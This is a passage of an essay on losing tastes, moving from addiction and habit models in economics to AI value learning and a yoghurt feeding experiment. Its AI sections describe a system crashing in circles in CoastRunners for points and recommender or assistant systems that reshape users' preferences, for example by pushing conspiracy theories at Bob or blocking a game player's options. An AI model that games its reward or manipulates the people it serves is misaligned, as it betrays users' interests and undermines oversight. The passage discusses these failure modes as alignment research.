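| None | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Heavy | 1 | 4 | 3 |

In the model, the heavy user enjoys the drug less than a beginner does (4 against 7) but has three times as much to gain from taking it, because life without it has become much worse. Economists have since measured habit formation in social media use. The model does not cover every kind of compulsion, because its heavy user still gets something out of each dose, unlike the cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose too low to feel.

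Critics of Stigler and Becker's earlier model complained that it portrayed addicts as happy. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, for instance after a divorce or a death, and that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from consuming the good. The second claim follows if the addict foresaw the consequences and weighed them properly, but not if a beginner looks only at the top row of the table and takes the 7 without expecting to end up in the bottom row.

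### The lapsed reader

Poetry is one of the beneficial goods. Suppose a year of reading it yields enjoyment equal to the reader's skill, k, and a year of light entertainment always yields 3. Skill rises by 1 after a year with reading and falls by 1 after a year without it. A reader with k = 5 has to stop for three years because of work, and her skill drops to 2. She now enjoys light entertainment more than poetry. The table shows her total enjoyment from that point if she returns to poetry and if she does not.

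| Years | Poetry | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20 | 15 |

If she returns, she will be one point worse off over two years but five points better off over five years. But if she looks only one year ahead, she will choose entertainment. Her skill will then fall to 1, so the next year she will choose entertainment by a wider margin, and she will never return.

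The length of the interruption matters. After one year away she would have had a skill of 4 and gone straight back to her books, and after two years she would have been indifferent. Becker and Murphy call this tipping point an unstable steady state, a level above which a habit strengthens itself and below which it dies out. They use it to explain how a temporary strain, such as fighting in Vietnam, could leave someone permanently addicted. In the same way, a few busy years could permanently end a taste for poetry.

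A reader who looks five years ahead will return to poetry unless she values each year at less than about 57 per cent of the one before. But she also has to foresee that her skill will recover. If she expects poetry to yield 2 every year, she will stay away however patient she is. *HorizonBench* (2026) cites research by George Loewenstein and colleagues on projection bias, people's tendency to expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will.

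Becker and Murphy think people are fairly good at looking ahead. They cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per head had fallen by 34 per cent eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Among men aged 21 to 24, smoking rates fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975. These figures are good evidence that many smokers respond to a well-publicised health warning. Nobody warns people about losing a taste, so the figures are little help in judging whether people foresee that loss.

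Not everyone should go back to poetry, even on these figures. After five years away the reader's skill would be 0, and she would need more than seven years of reading to gain more from poetry than from entertainment, so an elderly person might be right not to return to it. The speed of recovery matters too. If her skill were 2 but recovered by only half a point a year, five years of poetry would yield 15, the same as entertainment.

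Suppose she has a neighbour for whom poetry has always yielded 2 and always will. Both women choose entertainment every year, and both would truthfully report that they enjoy poetry a little less than entertainment. Their present choices don't show that one of them has lost something she could get back. This is an instance of the general result that choices alone do not determine a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes to represent what a person wants. Their past choices would show that only one of them used to read poetry, but she might have stopped because she had come to see the faults in it.

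Judging whether the shortsighted reader is making a mistake requires a view on impatience, even for someone who knows all the figures. Becker and Murphy count a person as rational however heavily they discount the future, though they ask whether someone who ignores the future entirely is rational. By that standard, she may be following her best plan. Stigler and Becker say in a footnote that consistently stable preferences imply a discount rate of zero, in which case 15 is worse than 20.

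### Steps that each look like an improvement

Economists who allow tastes to change lose the fixed function that made these comparisons possible. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2012), in *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. A person choosing between A and B may prefer whichever one they are used to. Von Weizsäcker suggests counting B as better if the person could move from A to B through a series of smaller steps, preferring each step at the time of taking it, and no such series leads back to A.

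This works only if the steps never lead back to the starting point. Von Weizsäcker imagines owning a piano and selling it for €500. Once it is gone, he misses it, values it at €700 and buys it back at that price. Then someone gives him €200, which leaves him with the same piano and the same amount of money as at the start, even though he welcomed every step.

He solves this by assuming that preferences are "adaptive", a word he uses more broadly than philosophers writing about sour grapes do. Preferences are adaptive in his sense if, whenever someone used to x prefers y, they still prefer y to x once they are used to y. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. The piano owner violates this condition because he stops preferring the money once he has it. As evidence that people generally satisfy it, von Weizsäcker cites experiments in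 which students given a coffee mug value it substantially more than students who were not given one.

von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, proves that improving steps never form a circle if preferences are adaptive and meet some further conditions. The further conditions are necessary. Suppose someone used to A ranks B first, then A, then C. Once used to B, they rank C first, then B, then A, and once used to C, they rank A first, then C, then B. These preferences are adaptive, yet they lead from A to B to C and back to A. To exclude such cases, von Weizsäcker assumes among other things that preferences vary continuously and that people prefer more of every good to less.

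He also gives a much simpler proof, which assumes that people enjoy any situation most once they are used to it. Suppose someone who is used to A scores A at 5 and B at 6. They move to B, get used to it, and now score it at 7. The next move has to beat 7, and the score to beat rises with each move. A never scores above 5, so they can never get back to it.

Harmful habits violate this assumption. In the drug example, someone who has never used the drug prefers using it, with an enjoyment of 7, to abstaining, with an enjoyment of 6. Once they are used to the drug, they still prefer using it, but the levels are now 4 and 1. Their preferences are adaptive, taking up the drug is an improving step, and no improving step leads back. So von Weizsäcker's criterion ranks using the drug above abstaining, although the person's enjoyment falls from 6 before they take it up to 4 once they are used to it.

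The criterion gives this result because of what von Weizsäcker calls the Improvement Axiom, which holds that people prefer a series of improving steps to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change, as long as they expect the steps never to lead back to where they started. He considers this a rather weak assumption. It seems reasonable for pianos and for cities, but someone who could foresee the years at 4 would turn down the year at 7. He also argues that people with the opposite preferences would be unlikely to last, because traders could keep selling them back their own pianos. That may be true, but a drug dealer can profit from customers without their ever returning to where they started.

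The criterion does not rank poetry against entertainment for the lapsed reader, because at k = 2 she would have to give up some enjoyment to read any poetry. Now suppose that ballads yield 4 from the start and build her skill as well as poetry does. She would willingly switch to ballads, and after three years her skill would reach 5 and she would prefer poetry. No improving step would lead her back to entertainment. Poetry would then count as better than entertainment, but only because ballads were available. Von Weizsäcker recognises that when where people end up depends on where they start, they may settle for the best option nearby and miss a better one further away.

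He also praises innovators who carry out projects that most people reject beforehand and approve of afterwards. But if preferences are adaptive, that approval, like the gladness of Harman's parents, is weak evidence that the change was good.

### Choosing one's own preferences

In the models so far, people's tastes change as a side effect of what they consume. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that people choose worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. When people evaluate a future outcome, they give their present worldview a weight of λ and the worldview they expect to hold by then a weight of 1 − λ. People with a low λ have what the paper calls a flexible mindset.

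Suppose a lover of poetry scores poetry at 5 and entertainment at 1, while a lover of entertainment scores poetry at 0 and entertainment at 6. If the poetry lover converts, she will choose entertainment. She values converting at 6(1 − λ) + 1λ, or 6 − 5λ, where λ is the weight she gives her present tastes. She values staying as she is at 5, so she converts if λ is below 0.2. The lover of entertainment never converts, because he would score a life of poetry at 5 at most, against 6 for staying as he is. When λ is 0, people compare lives as Bykvist recommends, by how much they would favour each life if they were living it. When λ is 1, they judge every life by their present tastes, as Paul the artist does when he scores the banker's life at 0.3.

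These results require a common scale for the two worldviews. Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, points out that this is a substantive assumption. If we add 2 to both of the poetry lover's scores, she still prefers poetry to entertainment by 4 points, so her choice of reading stays the same. But remaining a lover of poetry is now worth 7, and she will never convert. Observing what she reads could not show which pair of scores is right.

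Liu also shows that people can remain stuck between worldviews. In his example, a compromise scores 0 under both worldviews, while each worldview has a favourite action that scores 1 under that worldview and −3 under the other. Someone divided equally between the worldviews scores either favourite at −1. If λ is above one half, they keep to the compromise for ever, although they could adopt either worldview without penalty and would enjoy life more if they did. The example refutes a conjecture by Bernheim and colleagues that people with inflexible mindsets would end up with a single worldview. Liu warns against using the model to rank policies that give people different preferences.

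One such policy is a temporary ban. Bernheim and colleagues prove in their online appendix that, in a case with two worldviews like the one above, a long enough ban on an action makes a person permanently abandon the worldview that favours it. If a government closed the poetry shelves for long enough, readers would become lovers of entertainment and remain so after the shelves reopened. They would be content, but they would be choosing the wrong books by the standards they held before the ban.

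In the model, people can also adopt any available worldview by the next period simply by choosing it. This may be roughly true of someone deciding to take a more forgiving view of their job, but Darwin could not regain his taste for Shakespeare just by wanting to.

### Tastes that nobody discovers

Some people never find out what they like. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) mention that one of them assumed for years that celeriac was unpleasant, then tried it and liked it. They argue that economists are mistaken when they treat stable choices as a sign that people know their own preferences, because someone who stops trying new things will also choose the same things every time.

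An online experiment tested the idea with 646 people, who spent a small budget on imaginary goods over 10 or 20 rounds. Bread was always available and was worth 65 points a unit. The other nine goods were fictional fruits, each worth between 50 and 80 points, and they appeared only in some rounds. Participants began with a guess about each fruit's value that could be wrong by as much as 25 points, or 49 in some groups. Buying one unit revealed the true value, and the experimenters converted the points into money.

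Participants changed their minds mostly in the early rounds and then tried fewer new fruits. They learned the value of most fruits but not all, and the points they lost through ignorance fell over time without reaching zero. They were more likely to leave a fruit untried if it was rare, if their first guess of its value was low, or if they had a smaller budget or fewer rounds to play.

Their remaining beliefs also became too pessimistic. If a fruit is worth 55 and someone guesses 75, they will probably buy it and find out. If it is worth 75 and they guess 55, they will probably stick to bread and keep missing out on 10 points a unit. So a person's steady avoidance of something they have never tried is poor evidence that they would dislike it.

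The experimenters assigned the values, so the study shows how people search among goods, not how they come to enjoy them. Its conclusions hold only if tastes are fixed and one unit is enough to reveal them. That may be nearly true of celeriac, but it is false of the lapsed reader. Her first year back yields 2, which accurately measures her present enjoyment but is a bad guide to the 6 she would get in the fifth year. Trying poetry briefly would confirm her low opinion of it, as trying Shakespeare again confirmed Darwin's low opinion of Shakespeare. She would have to read for two years before she preferred poetry of her own accord.

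## Formal results on learning values from choices

Suppose a librarian wants to work out what the lapsed reader values from the reader's borrowing record alone. The record shows several years of poetry, a three-year gap, and light entertainment ever since. Computer scientists who study value learning have asked how much anyone could infer from such a record, and have found that choices alone establish very little about what a person values, however long the record is.

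### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, and a computer system learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total score. Writing a good reward function is difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and got a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course.

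Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour, so nobody has to write the function by hand. The system can then pursue the same goals in new situations, or more skilfully than the person could.

To infer rewards from choices, the system needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on their rewards. The simplest is that people always choose the option with the highest reward. A common alternative allows for slips by making the probability of each choice proportional to exp(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the reader chooses entertainment on 73 evenings in 100 and poetry on the other 27. Entertainment is then worth about one point more to her than poetry if β is 1, but only about half a point more if β is 2. The same choices can therefore come from a careless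 chooser with a strong preference or a careful chooser with a weak one.

### A reward function and a way of pursuing it

The uncertainty about β is part of a much larger problem. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. One member is a reward function, R. The other is a planner, p, which is whatever turns the person's rewards into actions, including all their biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that satisfies

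p(R) = π

There is one equation and there are two unknowns. For any reward function whatever, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, if only a planner that ignores the rewards and does what the person does anyway. These four pairs all fit the lapsed reader:

| What she values | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Entertainment more than poetry | Chooses what she values most |
| Poetry more than entertainment, once her skill has returned | Looks only one year ahead |
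| Nothing | Picks up entertainment out of habit |
| Poetry, and she detests entertainment | Always chooses what she values least |

If the top row is right, the reader may have learned something or merely changed, whereas the row below it describes a loss. More observation would not show which row is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The librarian might know, for instance, that two years of practice would make the reader prefer poetry again, and could take this as a sign either that practice restores a pleasure or that it leads people into a dull habit.

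Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the bottom two rows, silly as they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. To write the "habit" explanation, a programmer copies out a description of the reader's behaviour and adds an instruction to ignore rewards. A sensible explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. Reversing both members of a pair also takes very little code, so the claim that someone perversely pursues what she hates is about as simple as the claim that she sensibly pursues what she loves.

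Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than silly ones, because a sensible explanation must include a detailed description of the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of the effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible but unproved. Even if it is false, simplicity fails, because the proof about reversed pairs shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person loves from what she hates.

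People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that programmers would have to build such assumptions into an AI system. But the argument from lost tastes denies one of our most natural assumptions, that a calm, contented adult roughly chooses what is good for her.

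Evidence other than behaviour might help. In an example from an appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning would see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided they knew what the parts of her reasoning stood for. Similarly, it would help the librarian to know whether a good line of verse still gives the reader pleasure, which a borrowing record cannot show.

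Another appendix defines manipulation in terms of the pair. A system overrides a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour scores badly by that function. The definition is sensible, but nobody can apply it without first choosing a pair. For example, a librarian who sends only entertainment overrides the reader's reward function if the second row of the table is right, but serves her well if the top row is.

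*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning (2021)* gives a more encouraging result for a narrower problem. It studies how people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Suppose the reader borrows an unfamiliar book whenever she thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that she will enjoy it. This implies that she regards a missed pleasure as four times as bad as a dull evening. Her choices about books she is sure to love or hate would be the same at any threshold, so an observer has to infer hers from the doubtful cases. The paper proves that greater uncertainty makes such trade-offs easier to identify, and that an observer can recover them exactly even from people who decide imperfectly. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the paper already assumes that people's decisions reflect an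 aversion to mistakes. The result also does not help with a lost taste, because the threshold concerns books the reader would enjoy as she is now.

### Building in known biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, supply some of the missing assumptions by modelling particular human failings. Their simulated people can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. They can also be inconsistently impatient, dividing the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 is worth $3.44 to them now and the $100 only $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

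The model infers a person's probable tastes, beliefs and impatience from their route through a small town. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. So either she behaves very erratically, or she prefers the café and did not foresee the temptation. In another example, someone goes to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, whereas a model that doesn't allow for inconsistent impatience infers a preference for doughnuts.

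Evans and colleagues tested the model against human judgement, reasoning that people are good at reading each other's motives in familiar settings. In one experiment, 120 participants rated explanations of routes like Alice's and gave the highest ratings to those that mentioned giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is compatible with an even split.

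The approach makes three assumptions that cause difficulty for lost tastes: that the programmers have listed the right failings, that the person has one utility function that never changes, and that the human judges are right. The lapsed reader is impatient, and impatience is on the list, but the model would also have to include the fact that her enjoyment of poetry depends on practice. Darwin's case is harder, because he was not giving in to temptation when Shakespeare nauseated him. A model with a single fixed utility function would have to treat either his delight as a schoolboy or his nausea as an old man as a mistake or as noise. Human judges might not correct this, since most people who watched a contented man read novels would conclude that he liked novels best.

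A list of failings can also leave out an important one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest replacing the list with a general principle called resource rationality, which treats apparent mistakes as the result of using limited time and mental effort sensibly. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. Under this principle, people are unlikely to systematically pursue what they hate, so it may rule out the least plausible of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs. But it does not identify the lapsed reader's loss, because choosing an easy book after a hard day is a sensible use of limited effort whether or not she used to enjoy something better.

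### A reward function that the system can change

So far, the person's reward function has stayed fixed while the observer tried to find it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, instead assume that the reward function can change and that the observer knows every one the person might come to have. The difficulty is that the system's own actions affect which one they end up with.

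In this framework, a person is always in one of several cognitive states, which include their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function, which can score any action at any time, including actions the system takes when the person is in a different state. People have attitudes like this, such as hoping that their family will ignore what they say if they ever join a cult.

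In the main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. His two possible selves score the system's actions as follows.

| Who is scoring | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

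Natural Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, while Influenced Bob wants to see them even if he stops believing them. No policy is best by both Natural Bob's scores and Influenced Bob's.

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each action. The first act of influence lowers the total by 100 points, because natural Bob scores it. Each later one raises it by 100, because influenced Bob now scores them.

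| Steps | Total if it always does nothing | Total if it always influences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The system therefore scores higher by influencing Bob over any horizon longer than two steps. Natural Bob would score three steps of influence at −300, but the system counts his opinion only once before it changes his mind.

A fixed penalty only postpones the problem, even if becoming a conspiracy theorist is bad enough to justify one larger than −100. If natural Bob scored the first act of influence at −1,000, influence would still give the higher total over 13 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people who have two possible reward functions and cannot return to the original one. If their average score after the change is higher than the best average they could have had without it, influence is the best policy over a long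 enough horizon. Letting natural Bob raise his penalty to match the horizon does not help, since influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response. Even if neither raises his scores, the totals make sense only if a point means the same to both selves, which is the assumption Bykvist needed to compare the philosopher with the fiddler.

Economists who follow Stigler and Becker might object that Bob's reward function need not change, because his beliefs can be treated as part of his circumstances, like the skill that goes into music appreciation. Carroll and colleagues reply that this does not settle whose evaluation counts. The most natural fixed function scores each action by the person's state at the time, which favors influencing Bob. They also prove that once someone has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, the problem can always be rewritten with a single fixed reward function.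 A fixed function therefore implies an answer about whose evaluation counts, even if the person who wrote it never considered the question.

### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. In the table, Bob starts in his natural state and the system looks more than two steps ahead, except under the myopic objective. ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) allows a policy only if every self the person could become thinks it at least as good as doing nothing. It then excludes any policy that could be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

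| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influenced | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Influenced | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging every step | Left alone | Locks in the starting taste |
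| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Left alone | Cannot improve on the way tastes would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with a ban on altering how their tastes develop | Left alone | Rules out help as well as harm |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Allows harm that pays off immediately |
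| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the self chosen | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Left alone | Often allows nothing but inaction |

Several of these resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is something like final reward, or myopic reward if each answer counts separately. Learning a model of someone's preferences once and then optimising for it corresponds to initial reward. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward.

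#### Locking in a damaged taste

Under initial reward, the system gains nothing by giving the person new opinions, but this is safe for Bob only because his starting opinions are sound. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he recovered, it would draw him back in. Learning his preferences again every year would not necessarily help, because each year he would say he wanted to stay as he was.

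Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows how such a system could obstruct learning. A person and a robot play Overcooked, a game about running a kitchen. At first the player enjoys delivering finished soups but not putting onions in the pot, though each onion they put in makes them like that task more. A robot that maximises the player's initial rewards has a reason to stop them from ever putting an onion in the pot, since someone who had come to enjoy doing so would deliver fewer soups.

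A system that learned Darwin's tastes in 1876 could do the same with Shakespeare. It would have a reason to send him only novels, and perhaps even to discourage his son from talking about Handel. The real Darwin's regret might change what the system does if his reward function gave any weight to recovering his old pleasures, but the forgetful Darwin's reward function would give that no weight. Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from the tastes they start with. In a case adapted from Parfit's discussion of a would-be poet, an assistant steers a man into a life of poetry that he then hates.

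Some of the other objectives also preserve an existing loss of taste, though less obviously. Natural shifts reward uses the tastes a person would have had without the system. Darwin lost his taste for poetry without one, so this objective would use the tastes he had after the loss. ParetoUD would stop a librarian from damaging a keen reader's taste, because the reader objects. But it would also stop her from sending the forgetful Darwin any poetry if he rated the experience below being left alone, however grateful he might be afterwards.

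#### Making people easier to please

Real-time reward has the opposite fault. It favours whichever taste will produce the most reward, whatever the person wanted before. In the kitchen game, each soup requires three onions but only one delivery, so a player who likes onions can be pleased three times as often as one who likes deliveries. A robot that maximises real-time reward might therefore block access to the plates until the player gives up and learns to like onions.

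This objective can sometimes restore a lost taste. Over five years, it would have the librarian bring the lapsed reader back to poetry, because poetry yields 20 and entertainment only 15. But suppose that a year of game shows would be worth nothing to her that year but would give her a lasting taste for them worth 7 each year after. The total would then be 28, so the objective would have the librarian send game shows, even if the reader begged her not to. A hedonist could accept this if the scores measured pleasure accurately, but a recommender system's scores are usually clicks, which measure wanting at least as much as liking.

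Shortening the horizon protects Bob, since influencing him brings no net gain in score within two steps, but it makes other problems worse. In the paper's example of clickbait, a sensational headline earns a high score at once and then leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers every later score. A system that plans one step ahead posts the headline, while one that plans further ahead may not. A longer horizon can reveal a harm, but only if the person's later scores reflect it. Someone who has lost a taste and found another that pleases them equally well may give the same scores as before, in which case no horizon would be long enough to reveal the loss.

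### The same numbers for corruption and improvement

Carroll and colleagues also apply Bob's figures to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

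Most people would side with natural Bob against influenced Bob. Many would also side with energetic Diana against tired Diana, although she may have a right to be left in peace. Yet the two cases are mathematically identical. A rule that favors the starting self's preferences protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch, and a rule that favors the later self's preferences does the reverse. No single rule based only on the states, scores and effects of actions can both leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

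The story could equally be about education. A teacher might make a bored student read *King Lear* until she loves it, and a cult might make a lover of Shakespeare despise everything except the cult's pamphlets. If both people scored the process at −100 beforehand and 100 afterwards, the formalism could not distinguish the one who had learned something from the one who had suffered a loss.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on descriptions that leave out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false and that exercise is good for the heart. But they doubt that designers could include everything relevant, or that people would report it accurately in the form of scores. Someone who investigates how the change came about and what the person can now do may still be able to tell corruption from education, but the result implies that this evidence has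 to come from outside the scores.

### Judging how a change came about

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how a change happens, not by whether the new values are better. Her provisional test is how far the person directs the change and remains able to slow, stop or reverse it.

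Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he keeps listening until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley watches one jazz video after another because a recommender system keeps suggesting them. Ammann regards Daniel's change as legitimate, Elsa's as illegitimate and Finley's as somewhere in between. On this view, Bob's change would rightly count as illegitimate if the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist without his agreement, and Diana's trainer would count as legitimate if she had hired it and could switch it off.

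The test does not distinguish learning from loss, however. Nobody manipulated Darwin, and he could have picked up Wordsworth on any evening for thirty years, so his change passes about as well as Daniel's, at least until he could no longer turn back. Elsa's change fails, yet she may have gained a real capacity to enjoy jazz. Ammann would not regard this as a mistake, because she set out to judge the process and not the result, but finding out whether a person is worse off requires a further test.

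Ammann's warning about preventing legitimate change applies more directly to lost tastes. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. When people express what they care about as a simple measure, such as a student's grade average, they tend to stop noticing what the measure leaves out, and so are less likely to discover that it was a poor one. A librarian who counts only finished books might never wonder why Darwin no longer finishes any poetry. Ammann worries that AI systems will pursue such measures more effectively than people do. An assistant that suggests hobbies to fit someone's existing values, for example, could make them less likely to stumble on something new.

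### Reasons and roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong thing to aim at. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another, while people usually have reasons for their rankings, such as finding a book funny, beautiful or useful. They model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then acts. Sometimes the standards are too different to weigh, so the person has no complete ranking to discover.

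Keeping the standards separate could help with some lost tastes. Darwin might have said that *King Lear* was a great play but that he could no longer bear it, which would be good evidence of loss. When he reread the *Zoönomia*, he complained that it was full of speculation. Other readers could check that complaint, which suggests that he had learned something. A single score would have fallen in both cases. But the method depends on people keeping their old judgement after the enjoyment has gone. If the forgetful Darwin calls Shakespeare dull, and means both that the plays bore him and that they are bad, separating his standards doesn't help.

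For systems that help people over a long period, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose following the standards of a good assistant instead of the user's preferences at any one time. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. We judge human professionals in a similar way. We expect a good librarian to respect what readers ask for and also to mention things they might have overlooked, and she doesn't need a theory of welfare for this. The forgetful Darwin would probably do better with such a librarian than with one who maximised his ratings. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not explain how she could tell that he had lost a taste, and the people who negotiate her duties may have lost it too.

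### Limits on how a system may change people

*Constructive Alignment* proposes five constraints on the changes a system may cause while it tries to improve people's lives. It treats a person's preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values.

The first constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers. The real Darwin had this conflict because he valued poetry but could not bear to read it. The forgetful Darwin has none, so he satisfies the constraint better. A system could reduce the real Darwin's conflict by restoring his taste or by helping him forget it, and coherence alone gives no reason to prefer restoring it.

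Reflective endorsement requires that people, looking back from their final state, not reject what has happened to them. Like final reward, it judges a change by the values of the person who results from it. Influenced Bob and the forgetful Darwin would both approve of their changes. The paper also mentions requiring endorsement over a longer period, which might detect regret that later faded but would not help if the person never felt any.

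Under bounded influence, the system may move a person's preferences only so far, and only so fast, from where they would have been under some baseline policy. This could slow a recommender system that was weakening someone's taste for long books. But the limit is the same whichever way the preferences move. If the forgetful Darwin's taste for poetry would stay at 2 out of 10 without the system, raising it to 6 uses as much of the allowance as lowering a keen reader's taste from 6 to 2. The choice of baseline can also change the result, and the paper suggests that educational systems might be compared with a human tutor. A designer who chose a poetry tutor as Darwin's baseline would already have decided that poetry was worth teaching him. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect harm such as addiction.

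The constraint on epistemic integrity is more useful. It forbids a system to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences, but allows it to correct such errors where there is good evidence. If the forgetful Darwin believes that he never cared for poetry, he is making a factual error that his old letters would disprove. Showing him the letters would not bring back the pleasure, but it might give him a reason to try to regain it.

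The last constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, requires a system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. This supports including a book of poetry in Darwin's monthly parcel. But the constraint gives less protection as the system becomes more certain, and a reader who contentedly finishes the same kind of book every month gives the system little reason for doubt.

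## Laboratory experiments on gaining and losing enjoyment

Unlike the librarian, an experimenter can read the lapsed reader a line of verse and ask whether she enjoys it. Experimenters can also decide at random who gets which foods, books or pictures. In much of the other evidence on taste, people who keep up an activity may have liked it more to begin with, and random assignment removes that doubt. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on losing a taste for Shakespeare, but psychologists and nutrition researchers have run them on pudding, soup, lemonade and paintings, where a few weeks or months might be enough to change what people enjoy. The researchers measure how much people want a thing, how much they like it and sometimes how well they perceive it, but not whether it is good for anyone.

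### Eight weeks of rich yoghurt

Edwin Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing*, tested fairly directly whether exposure can damage enjoyment. They asked 49 healthy adults of normal weight to add two yoghurts a day to their usual diet for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 26 people to a yoghurt high in fat and sugar and 23 to one with the same calories but little fat or sugar. Before and after the eight weeks, everyone tasted four puddings, ranging from fat-free to 15.6 per cent fat, and rated how much they wanted each one, how much they liked it and how fatty it seemed.

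Compared with the other group, people who had eaten the rich yoghurt came to want the fat-free pudding less. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the yoghurts had no effect (p = 0.0004). The rich-yoghurt group also came to like the pudding less, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers first found no significant sign that the two diets had changed liking for some puddings more than for others (p = 0.31). They then compared the groups' liking for the fat-free pudding alone, because animal studies had led them to predict a fall there, and got p = 0.015. This is a legitimate way to test a prediction made in advance. But if they had been equally interested in all four puddings, the simplest correction for running four tests would have required a p-value below 0.0125, and the result would have just missed.

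The result for wanting did pass the broader test, with a reported p-value of 0.039. But the F statistic printed beside it (2.56) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, so one of the two printed numbers is probably a mistake.

Participants rated the fattiness of the puddings much as before, so they could still tell a lean pudding from a rich one. The researchers did not test the smallest amount of fat people could detect, and say that participants may have become somewhat less sensitive at that level. If the fall in liking is real, a test of whether people could tell the puddings apart would have missed it.

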